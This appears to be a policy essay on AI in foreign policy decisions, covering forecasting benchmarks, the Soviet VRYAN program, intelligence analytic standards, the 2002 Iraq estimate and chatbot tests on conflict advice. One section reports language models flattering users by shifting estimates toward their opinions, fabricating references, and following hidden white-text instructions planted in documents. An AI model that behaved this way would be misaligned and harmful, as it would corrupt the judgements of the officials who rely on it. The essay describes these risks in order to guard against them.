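Language models are harder to fit into Goldfarb and Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement. A minister can ask one whether to mobilise, and its answer may be that national credibility is worth the expense. Lindsay counts generative AI as statistical prediction too. He is right about the mechanism, but text that imitates a good adviser will usually include an opinion about what matters. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that some widely used models favour escalation more than others. This difference could come from different predictions about the rival or from different weights on the outcomes, and the recommendation alone doesn't show which.

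The premise that judgement stays human is an assumption, which Agrawal and colleagues state explicitly. They defend it by arguing that, outside simple closed environments, an AI had no way to infer what people value. Training language models on people's ratings is a rough way to infer this, although the raters are not the cabinet members whose values would matter in foreign policy. Lindsay, in remarks on the article published by Georgia Tech, asked when we would automate judgement and whether some parts of it could never be automated.

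The democratic point still holds that the leaders a country has chosen should decide how much it risks. The economic claim that AI prediction increases demand for human judgement looks weaker, because it holds only if there is no easy substitute for that judgement. A minister who can get a forecast and a plausible view of how much each outcome matters from the same AI system may put less effort into forming her own view. Good judgement could then become more valuable to the country while less of it goes into decisions. Goldfarb and Lindsay have shown why governments ought to want more human judgement, but it doesn't follow that they will get it.

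### Whether governments can state their aims

A defender of the division can reply that hidden weights are an administrative failure. Officials could set the weights themselves, write them down and require the software to display them. The State Department has tried something similar. CNAS (2017), another Washington think tank, describes how the department's narcotics bureau used forecasting tournaments to help decide how much to invest in technology for manual eradication in Colombia. The forecasts had the most impact when they differed from the office's consensus and when officials also had a framework for quantifying intangible benefits.

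Officials need only limited precision for this. In the mobilisation example, ministers have to agree whether the cost is more or less than 12, but not whether it is 9 or 11. For the sanctions packages, they have to decide whether a dollar lost at home matters more than 1.33 dollars lost by the target. Software can calculate these thresholds and show them beside the ranking, which gives ministers more to challenge than the ranking alone.

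Political aims often fail even this test. Lindsay notes that war colleges urge strategists to define clear goals, but in practice the goals are "ambiguous, contested, and evolving" and armed forces fall back on measuring their own performance. In the Korean War, for example, the United States intervened in June 1950 to push North Korea's army out of the South. By October it was trying to unify the country, a goal it gave up after China entered the war.

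Leaders may also have reasons to keep their aims vague. Two parties in a coalition can support the same deployment for incompatible reasons, and writing down the weights might cause the government to collapse. A rival that learned the weights could exploit them. If it knew that the government would mobilise only above 25 per cent, it could try to keep its visible preparations just below that level. Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that when AI gets good at solving a problem, "a savvy adversary will attempt to change the problem". A government could keep the weights secret, but then the public couldn't check them.

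Officials are often reluctant to make even their forecasts explicit. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, notes that practitioners rarely state their uncertainty explicitly, and finds their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". Officials who seldom give a probability for an invasion are also unlikely to state how much weight they give to losing a province.

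The sanctions program still can't rank anything without some value of w, and if ministers won't choose one, a contractor will. If the cabinet can't agree, it would do better to ask for a separate ranking under each faction's weights than to accept a single list that conceals the disagreement. Open weights are most useful for decisions that recur under a steady policy, such as export licences, because officials can set them once and correct them as results come in. In a war, the cabinet would have to reset them whenever its aims changed. In October 1950, a planning program still using June's weights would have ranked plans by how well they restored the border between North and South Korea, although Washington had by then decided to unify the country.

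## How well machines forecast political events

Events eventually show how accurate a forecaster is, whereas nobody can prove that a cabinet chose the wrong weights. The simplest argument for giving machines more authority therefore starts with forecasting. Its first premise is that when officials have to rely on a forecast, they should give more weight to the more accurate forecaster. Its second is that machines forecast political events more accurately than people do, or soon will. If both are true, officials should give machines' forecasts more weight than people's. This conclusion covers only prediction, not judgement.

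When two forecasts are combined, the less accurate one usually still deserves some weight. Suppose a machine and a diplomat both estimate how many weeks a besieged city can hold out. Neither tends to guess high or low, their errors are unrelated, and the average squared error is 4 for the machine and 9 for the diplomat. The best weighted average gives the diplomat's estimate a weight of 4/13, about 31 per cent, and has an average squared error of about 2.8, lower than the machine's alone. But if both estimates are based on the same newspapers, their errors will tend to coincide, and once the correlation between those errors reaches two thirds, the best weight for the diplomat's estimate is zero. A government with a good machine therefore benefits most from a human forecaster who has information that the machine lacks.

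The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the argument its modern form in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same things, such as which parolees would reoffend, and in almost all of them the formula did at least as well. Meehl allowed for exceptions, such as when a formula predicts that a man will make his weekly Friday trip to the cinema but the clinician knows he has just broken his leg. Meehl and his colleagues later noted that clinicians who were free to overrule a formula tended to find too many such exceptions.

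Philip Tetlock, also a psychologist, extended the comparison to politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over nearly two decades. On average, the experts barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that the recent trend would continue. The American government then funded attempts to do better, including a forecasting tournament that began in 2010, described in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026). Tetlock's team entered it and identified a small group of volunteers who kept beating everyone else, whom they called "superforecasters". According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as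 ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Because Tetlock's experts were easy to beat, researchers now compare machines with superforecasters instead.

### Keeping score

Most of these comparisons use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a model gives an 80 per cent chance that a ceasefire will last the month, and it does, and a 30 per cent chance of a coup that never comes:

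ceasefire: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
coup: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The model's score is the average, 0.065. Lower is better, and answering 50 per cent to every question gives a score of 0.25 (*AIA Forecaster*, 2025).

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a model gives 30 per cent to each of 100 events and about 30 happen, it is well calibrated at that level. But a well-calibrated forecaster can be useless. Suppose 10 of 100 border disputes end in shooting. One forecaster gives every dispute a 10 per cent chance. This is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.09, but it doesn't help a minister decide which dispute to worry about. Another forecaster gives 30 per cent to 20 of the disputes, of which 6 end in shooting, and 5 per cent to the other 80, of which 4 do. This forecaster is equally well calibrated and much more useful, but its Brier score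 is only slightly better, at 0.08.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy separated these effects by splitting the Brier score into three parts: the uncertainty in the events themselves, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for telling cases apart. Both forecasters start from an uncertainty of 0.09 and have no calibration penalty, but the second gets a credit of 0.01. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies Murphy's method to language models.

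A low score can also mean that the questions were easy. If an event happens 1 per cent of the time, a forecaster who always says 1 per cent will score about 0.01 without knowing anything about the individual cases. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which draws 3,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, therefore compares language models with the base rate, meaning how often such events occur. A government should ask a supplier for the same comparison before buying a system on the basis of its score.

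### Level with the best human forecasters

The best-known test, ForecastBench, uses questions about events that haven't happened yet, so, as the research organisation Epoch AI notes, no system can have seen the answers in training. Its "dataset" questions are generated automatically from statistical series, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. Its "market" questions come from platforms where people bet on or predict events. In 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), the general public 0.121, and leading language models between 0.122 and 0.136.

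That gap has likely closed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards what is stale or irrelevant, and collects forecasts from several models. Another language model then examines their reasoning before the system gives a final figure. The system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Humans had still led on those questions in April, by 80.3 points to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

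Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human scores date from a single exercise in 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Teams that discuss and revise their forecasts do better. The institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time, and plans a new round of human forecasts.

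Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by having professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots each season. A score of zero means that a team of the ten best bots did as well as a team of ten professionals, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for the summer season, a gap that chance could easily produce between equal teams. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the larger team did not do better.

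AI entrants have also done well in open competition. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, treats such wins as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

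On questions that resolve within a few months, the best machines are about as good as the best people. A foreign ministry's own staff are easier to beat than superforecasters, since *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that national security officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. Machines are also much cheaper and faster. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from superforecasters costs more than 10,000 dollars and takes up to a week of work, while one from the AI firm FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, another AI forecasting firm, has worked for the British government.

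The machines may owe their accuracy to the people who bet in prediction markets. ForecastBench shows its entrants the current market price for some questions, and Good Judgment cites an earlier finding that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entrants and, after allowing for the number of tests, found none that demonstrably beat the price they were given. The superforecasters' median didn't demonstrably beat it either, so this doesn't show that humans forecast better. But it matters to governments, because a system that relies on market prices would have none to use for a question about a secret ultimatum.

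### What the tournaments ask

Overall forecasting scores combine foreign policy questions with questions on other subjects. The Metaculus Cup included questions on data-centre regulation, a hantavirus outbreak and the price of oil. Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench's market questions have included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. The Forecasting Research Institute's parity announcement gives no separate figure for geopolitical questions, so a ministry can't tell from it whether machines match superforecasters on coups and ceasefires, or do worse on those and make up the difference on subjects such as share prices.

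Some researchers test political forecasting separately. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) lists projects in which language models predict UN Security Council votes and events in the Middle East. It also cites a 2025 finding that models usually revise their forecasts too little and inconsistently when they receive new evidence. That would be a serious defect in a crisis, when officials need to know how much a new troop movement should change a forecast. However, systems have improved a great deal since that finding.

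Officials also need to know what will happen if they impose sanctions and what will happen if they don't, but forecasting tournaments seldom include such conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought the systems still trailed the top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal cause and effect, as the mobilisation example showed.

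### Early warning and the problem of rare events

Statistical models were forecasting armed conflict before chatbots existed. Researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo run one of the best known, ViEWS. Each month it forecasts deaths from fighting over the following three years for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. It uses records of past violence and data on factors such as political institutions, population and economic conditions.

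Recent violence is usually the best predictor of more violence. A model can therefore score well by forecasting that existing wars will continue, which foreign ministries already expect. Predicting war in countries that have been at peace is harder. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022), by Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, looks for signs of such wars in the topics of more than four million newspaper articles. These outbreaks are rare, which makes them difficult to forecast even with a very good model.

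Suppose that war breaks out in 1 per cent of the cases a system monitors. The system detects 90 per cent of the outbreaks and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of the cases that stay peaceful. In 10,000 cases, the results would be:

| | War breaks out | Peace holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System warns | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| System stays silent | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

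Only 90 of the 585 warnings are true, or about 15 per cent. An official who hears that the system "catches 90 per cent of wars" may think that a warning means a 90 per cent chance of war. To make half its warnings true without missing more wars, the system would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because this system is right in about 95 per cent of cases, while one that never gave a warning would be right in 99 per cent.

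A warning that means a 15 per cent chance of war is still useful, because the risk has risen fifteenfold. It would justify a telephone call, another satellite pass or a review of evacuation plans, which would do little harm if the alarm were false. It rarely justifies an action that would be disastrous in the 85 per cent of cases where no war follows. Officials can also consult a second system. If it has the same error rates and also gives a warning, and its errors are unrelated to the first system's, the probability of war rises to about 77 per cent. If both systems learned from the same news reports, the second warning may add almost nothing.

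### When there is no record to check

Even this calculation requires known error rates, and nobody knows them for great-power crises. Suppose that nuclear powers have had twenty serious crises with one another and that none led to nuclear war. If the risk of nuclear war was 1 per cent in each crisis, the chance of avoiding it in all twenty was about 82 per cent. If the risk was 5 per cent, the chance was still about 36 per cent. Twenty cases are too few for any model to establish which figure is right, although a president might accept a 1 per cent risk but not a 5 per cent one.

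Testing language models on past crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, doesn't reliably measure how well they forecast, because their training data includes the outcomes. Telling a model to pretend not to know the outcome doesn't reproduce real ignorance, according to research cited in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*. More recent tests have the same problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews earlier claims that machines had caught up with superforecasters and casts doubt on several of them, partly because the systems answered questions whose outcomes were already online.

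Forecasts can also change the behaviour they predict. Suppose a model gives a 40 per cent chance that a neighbour will invade, so the government reinforces the border and the neighbour does not attack. The model may have been exactly right about the risk without reinforcement, but it receives a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A model that gave a 5 per cent chance would receive 0.0025, and a ministry that chose its software by score would keep that one, even though it had understated the risk. Conversely, if a forecast leads to a mobilisation that provokes the attack, a model that overstated the risk will appear accurate.

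Many of the most important questions are also hard to score. "Will sanctions weaken the regime?" has no agreed answer, so a tournament would ask instead whether the currency will fall below some rate by December. But the currency may fall because of a bad harvest, or hold while the regime weakens. Questions about the distant future take too long to score. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether Americans' colds and other respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, it put the chance at 7 per cent. Its reasons were sensible, but nobody can score the forecast for fourteen years, and a strategy towards a rival power may take as long to judge.

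Defenders of machine forecasting reply that human forecasters face all these difficulties too. No living diplomat has seen enough great-power wars to learn how they start. An ambassador's warning can change events just as a computer's can. People also make their forecasts harder to score by saying that war is "a real possibility", which no outcome can refute, whereas a machine will give a number. Unlike an ambassador, a machine can have its memory of a forecast erased and its instructions changed, so a developer can run the question again to see what made the difference.

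The reply refutes the view that we should trust the ambassador merely because the machine is untested. But the argument from accuracy still fails, because it requires the machine to be *better* than the ambassador, and we have no grounds for ranking one untested forecaster above another. A good record on short-term questions is some evidence of skill on harder ones, for people as well as machines, but that evidence weakens as the questions become less like those in the test. The tournament results support seriously considering a machine's forecast alongside a good human forecaster's when deciding whether to send a convoy through a blockade, but they don't support letting the machine's forecast determine the decision.

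### The Soviet computer that measured the danger of war

In the late 1970s the KGB told the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the strategic balance without a computer. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was partly declassified in 2015, describes the resulting program. It was called VRYAN, after the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and went into service in 1979. Its designers reportedly chose the factors that they thought had decided the Second World War. The program combined 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, which about 200 KGB employees kept up to date.

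VRYAN fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at 60, and preferred 70. They treated 40 as the critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they couldn't guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score was 45. The Politburo reportedly received results monthly.

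The program measured relative strength, but its users read the score as the danger of attack. KGB analysts connected the two by assuming that the United States might strike if it gained decisive superiority. Since the United States had never launched a first strike, nobody could check that assumption or the 40,000 weights. The data included the Soviet budget, labour pool and currency reserves, so a bad year for the Soviet economy could bring the score closer to 40 even if the United States did nothing. A number presented as a measurement may have been especially convincing to the Soviet leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

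It is uncertain how far VRYAN influenced the Politburo. The board found no evidence that anyone had tied the program to military plans, and much of the board's account rests on secret sources. The effect on intelligence collection is clearer. In May 1981 the KGB's chief, Yuri Andropov, told his officers that Washington was preparing for war, and he made finding evidence of a surprise attack their highest priority. The collection programme shared the computer's name, though the CIA (1997) calls it RYAN. The CIA concludes that the Soviet fears were probably genuine. By 1983 KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new. KGB headquarters asked its London officers to watch banks, post offices and slaughterhouses.

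The London officers who worked on these requests didn't believe an attack was coming, but they sent what Moscow wanted. In March 1984 they took a story about a cruise-missile exercise from a British newspaper and cabled it home as a top-priority report. They also reported a local campaign for blood donors, because Moscow had listed blood drives as a sign of war, and headquarters praised that report as especially interesting. The reports omitted context and specific sources, so Moscow couldn't easily tell how weak the evidence was. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board calls this a self-reinforcing cycle, in which the leaders' anxiety produced more reports and the reports increased their anxiety. In the terms of the earlier calculation, Moscow thought the reports were second opinions, but they mostly repeated its own view.

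The Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. American analysts, working without such a computer, twice concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The board thought the evidence didn't justify such confidence. It recommended that on questions this serious, analysts set out each plausible reading with a rough probability and an estimate of the risk of wrongly rejecting it.

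## Machine analysis in intelligence and diplomacy

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), now requires American analysts to do something close to what the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board recommended in 1990. The directive comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies. It covers all the agencies' assessments, with no exception for machine-drafted work, so an analyst who uses a language model has to meet the same standards as one who doesn't.

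### What an assessment has to show

Analysts must describe where their evidence comes from and how good it is. That includes whether a source was in a position to know, what motivates him, how old his information is, and whether someone may be using him to deceive. In the blockade example, a report that the navy has cancelled leave deserves more weight if it comes from an intercepted order than from a sailor's cousin. A language model connected to the agency's files can find the report, cite it for the sentence that depends on it, and repeat any information the file contains about the cousin. But it can't meet him, and if nobody has recorded that he owes money to a foreign spy, the model can't take that into account. A model that answers from its training alone can't reliably link a sentence to any source, because training blends millions of documents.

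Analysts must also use fixed terms for how likely an event is. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 per cent, "likely" means 55 to 80, and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Confidence is separate and concerns the basis for the judgement. Suppose two analysts both put the chance of shooting at 60 per cent. One has a dozen good reports from different sources, and a thirteenth would hardly change her estimate. The other has a single rumour, and a second could take him down to 30. Both would write "likely", but she can claim much more confidence. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies have used them inconsistently.

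A language model can estimate probabilities, and its estimates may be good on short-term questions. It can also label a judgement "moderate confidence", but the label is useful only if it reflects the evidence. Software can help an analyst check this by rerunning the question with a different report left out each time. If leaving out one report lowers the estimate from 60 to 30 per cent, the analyst knows which source to investigate.

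Assessments must keep information, assumptions and judgements apart. "The navy turned back two tankers" is information, "the intercepted order is genuine" is an assumption, and "the navy is preparing to use force" is a judgement. A model can label sentences this way, but its summaries can also obscure these distinctions. It may shorten "a port official claims that the frigates loaded live ammunition" to "the frigates have loaded live ammunition", and the next reader will take a claim for a fact.

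Language models are most useful for the fourth requirement, which is to consider alternatives. A model can write five explanations for the fleet's movements in a minute, and people CETaS interviewed in the British government suggested using AI to argue against draft assessments. But five explanations aren't much use unless somebody can tell which is right, so ODNI also wants analysts to identify signs that would make each one more or less likely. For example, hospital ships leaving port would point to an invasion more than to an exercise. A model can propose such signs, but an analyst has to know whether anyone can observe them.

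The remaining standards concern relevance, clear argument, accuracy, charts, and explaining why a judgement has changed. A model can help with all of these, but explaining changes needs care because the model's estimate may move from 60 per cent on Monday to 50 per cent on Tuesday without any new evidence.

### The Iraq estimate of 2002

Human analysts have failed these standards badly. NIU recounts that Congress ordered regular reviews of analysts' work in 2004, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. American agencies wrote that estimate in about three weeks in the autumn of 2002, judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of March 2003, American search teams found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles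 Robb reported on the failure in 2005.

Ordinary software that linked every report to the person behind it could have caught some of the errors. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories rested mainly on one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated about a hundred reports from him, which looked like a lot of evidence. The same agency had declared another defector a fabricator in May 2002, but his story still reached the estimate.

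Analysts also took increased sightings of a suspicious type of lorry at Iraqi weapons depots as a sign of chemical weapons, although American satellites had begun photographing the depots more often. If the lorries appear in 10 of 20 photographs one year and 25 of 50 the next, the number of sightings has more than doubled but the rate hasn't changed. A simple program would have calculated the rate by dividing the number of sightings by the number of photographs.

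A language model could also have spotted that letters about a uranium sale from Niger were forged, since one bore the name of a minister who had left office about a decade earlier. UN nuclear inspectors discovered the forgery partly by searching the internet. However, the American government received the letters only after the agencies had finished the estimate, so the check could have corrected later speeches but not the estimate.

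A machine would have been less likely to settle the argument over Iraq's aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, while the Energy Department's specialists correctly thought they were for rockets. A model could have summarised the disagreement, but the intelligence estimate already included the specialists' dissent, and readers needed to know whom to believe. A model that counted agencies would have favoured the CIA's view, because most agencies shared it.

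The deepest error was the assumption that Iraq was hiding its weapons. Inspectors had found a much larger nuclear programme than expected after the war of 1991, and Saddam Hussein had obstructed them for years, so analysts took a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Suppose analysts start out 90 per cent sure that weapons exist, and think that any one search would miss them 80 per cent of the time. If ten independent searches find nothing, the probability should fall to

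(0.9 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1) ≈ 49 per cent.

If the analysts assume instead that the searches would always miss the weapons, the probability stays at 90 per cent however many searches fail. Software could have improved the analysis by making them choose a figure and defend it. But a model trained on a decade of American assessments would probably have reproduced the same assumption. CETaS describes a similar case, in which a system trained on past military intelligence repeats old assessments instead of reflecting present circumstances.

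### Invented sources, agreement, deception and shared errors

Language models sometimes produce references to works that don't exist. In October 2025 the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government, which it had used a language model to help prepare. An academic had found invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment in the report. fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?*, a sceptical essay about American diplomacy, cites a test in which popular AI tools failed to give accurate citations 60 per cent of the time on average. Newer tools probably do better, but even a real reference may not support the sentence it's attached to, so somebody has to read the source.

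A model's answer may also follow the user's opinion. Training on people's ratings encourages this, because people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. An analyst who asks why the blockading fleet is preparing to invade will probably get a case for invasion, while a colleague who asks why it's only exercising will probably get a case that it's an exercise. ODNI forbids analysts to let a preferred policy influence their judgement, but this effect could lead them to break the rule without noticing. An agency can measure the effect by submitting the same evidence twice with opposite opinions attached. If the model gives a 70 per cent chance of invasion to a user who expects one and 40 per cent to a user who doesn't, the users' opinions account for the 30-point difference.

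Hostile states can plant material for models to find. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a network of pro-Kremlin websites in about a third of their answers. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found a rate of only about 5 per cent, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Intelligence analysts often work on such subjects, so the lower figure is less reassuring for them than for members of the public with ordinary questions. A document can also contain hidden instructions, such as white text on a white page that tells a model to describe the writer as trustworthy. A human reader won't see the text, but the model processes it with the rest of the document and may follow it.

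When many agencies rely on one model, they may all make the same mistake. Suppose each of three allied governments has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the blockade. All three will be wrong one time in a thousand if their errors are unrelated, but one time in ten if they all use the same model's reading. They may then treat their agreement as confirmation. Curveball's stories misled several governments in much the same way.

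Models often make the same mistakes, which weakens the common advice to consult several of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. An analyst who has read the original reports but hasn't yet seen the model's summary is a better check than another model.

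### What agencies and ministries use AI for

Intelligence agencies disclose little about their own systems. The heads of GCHQ and Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee wrote in 2024 that AI was not new to them, but the CETaS study they were introducing was unclassified, so it left out the extent of its use. The New York Times reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that lets analysts question simulated versions of foreign leaders. This could be a good way to prepare for a meeting, but the simulation is based only on what the agency has collected, so its answers aren't new evidence about the leader.

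Foreign ministries are more open. The US State Department introduced its own chatbot, StateChat, in 2024. By June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users across 98 per cent of American diplomatic posts, according to IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook*. Most of the documented work is search, translation, summary and drafting. Such help is attractive to a department that produced an average of 6,300 diplomatic cables a day in 2023, according to *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI* by the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal programme that helped pay for StateChat.

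In the department's own survey, 90 per cent of regular users said the chatbot saved them time. Those who disagreed often complained that checking the output took longer than doing the task by hand. That complaint matters more than its frequency suggests, because some of the satisfied users may have saved time by not checking.

The department also planned to use StateChat to help pick the members of the panels that decide on diplomats' promotions, according to Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025). Its next step is agents, which can carry out a task in several stages without a new prompt for each one. Amy Ritualo, the department's acting chief data and AI officer, said in April 2026 that agents might stress-test policies but would not make foreign policy decisions, according to FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026).

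Letting software draft but not advise is a sensible rule, but there is no clear line between the two. If software condenses 6,300 cables into two pages, its selection determines which warnings the secretary of state will see. Search is safer because the official gets the cables themselves and can look for others. Officials should check summaries more than search results, and recommendations most of all.

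*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, proposes that the department go further by adopting negotiation modelling, predictive dashboards and promotions that depend partly on the successful use of AI. The promotion proposal seems unwise, because diplomats whose careers depend on using AI successfully would have less reason to report that it had misled them.

The Futures Lab at CSIS has built a negotiation tool, called Strategic Headwinds, for the war in Ukraine. As WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* explains, researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's position, and the model searches for areas of agreement that could lead to a ceasefire. This can save mediators a lot of reading. However, treaties come only from successful negotiations, so they can't show which proposals also appeared in failed ones.

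News articles have a different limitation, because negotiators don't publish what they would accept. Suppose one army publicly demands that the other withdraw 40 kilometres but would settle for 15. The other publicly offers 5 but would withdraw up to 20. Their public positions don't overlap, although any withdrawal between 15 and 20 kilometres would satisfy both sides. A mediator trusted by both sides might discover this, but a model that has read only their public statements has little evidence of it.

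General-purpose models may not recognise the subject. When the lab's researchers asked one about deterrence in the Arctic, it treated deterrence as a police matter and discussed arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the lab, thinks training on treaties and diplomatic cables can fix such errors. Another project, CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict*, gives mediators more limited tools that organise documents and track proposals from one draft to the next. Mediators can check this work against the documents, so these tasks are a better starting point for AI than proposing peace terms.

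### Testing chatbots on live conflicts

People in war zones already ask chatbots for advice. In *AI on the Frontline*, Bussemaker and Freeman (2025) tested six free chatbots for the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), a non-governmental organisation that works on peace negotiations. With help from experts on each country, they wrote three requests in the voices of a Jesuit priest in Mexico who wanted to open talks with a drug cartel, a teacher and activist in Darfur, and a Kurdish moderate in Aleppo.

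IFIT staff scored the first answer from each chatbot without knowing which had written it. They used ten criteria, including whether the chatbot asked about the facts and the user's goals, disclosed risks, considered alternatives to negotiation and respected local knowledge. A "strong yes" scored 10 points, a "yes" 5, a "no" 0 and a "strong no" −5. The maximum was 100 and the pass mark was 50, equivalent to a "yes" on every criterion. In August 2026 the institute published a repeat of the test, *AI Conflict Resolution Advice Has Improved but is Still Failing*.

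| Chatbot | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24.8 | 47.0 |
| Claude | 22.3 | 42.0 |
| Grok | 32.1 | 41.5 |
| DeepSeek | 20.7 | 31.6 |
| Gemini | 37.8 | 30.6 |
| Mistral | 23.3 | 30.2 |
| Average | 26.7 | 37.1 |

The chatbots' worst failing in 2025 was that they hardly ever asked questions. They averaged 0.2 out of 10 for checking the facts of the conflict and 0.1 for checking the user's goals, yet their answers averaged 638 words. An experienced mediator would want to know a good deal about the cartel before advising a priest on how to approach it.

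IFIT's *Simple Upgrades to LLM Prompts Could Mitigate AI's Main Weaknesses* (2025) retested the same chatbots with a paragraph of instructions to ask questions, disclose risks and follow the institute's other principles. The average score rose by 17.3 points, with ChatGPT reaching 59.7 and DeepSeek 50.3. The retest left out the Darfur request, and the original average on the other two was 28.4, so the like-for-like gain is closer to 16 points. The instructions also came from the scoring criteria, so the chatbots were partly following the marking scheme. Still, foreign ministries should include such a paragraph in their prompts, because it can make a chatbot ask for relevant information, such as what a priest knows about the cartel.

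These scores measure whether advice follows good practice as IFIT understands it, not whether it would have worked. No human advisers answered the same requests, so the test can't show that chatbots are worse than the advice people would otherwise get. In Darfur, people may have no other advice. Real users can also ask follow-up questions. The results are good evidence against acting on a chatbot's first answer, but weaker evidence against consulting one at all.

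### Telling ministers what the machine contributed

A foreign minister usually receives machine output through an analyst, who has to explain how far to trust it. CETaS tested such explanations on 16 senior British officials in an exercise about election security. The officials received invented intelligence attributed to a fictional but plausible AI system. They questioned it much more closely than they would ordinary intelligence, and wanted evidence from sources they could understand. They were more willing to believe that AI could identify an event than that it could determine its cause. Officials with technical knowledge led the discussion, and one without it didn't feel confident enough to make a decision.

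These officials knew people were watching them and that the exercise was about AI. A minister with ten minutes to read a summary may be much less careful, especially if nobody mentions that a machine helped write it.

CETaS proposed that analysts reduce a system's many technical measures to two, accuracy and past consistency, and combine these into a single confidence rating. Readers could ask for a technical annex. A single rating is convenient but can hide important differences between systems. One system may be very accurate on old data and erratic on new cases, while another is mediocre on both. If both get a "medium" rating, a minister can't tell that the first may fail in a new kind of crisis. CETaS also recommended briefings before major decisions and a formal accreditation scheme, because the British government had no agreed minimum technical standards for such systems.

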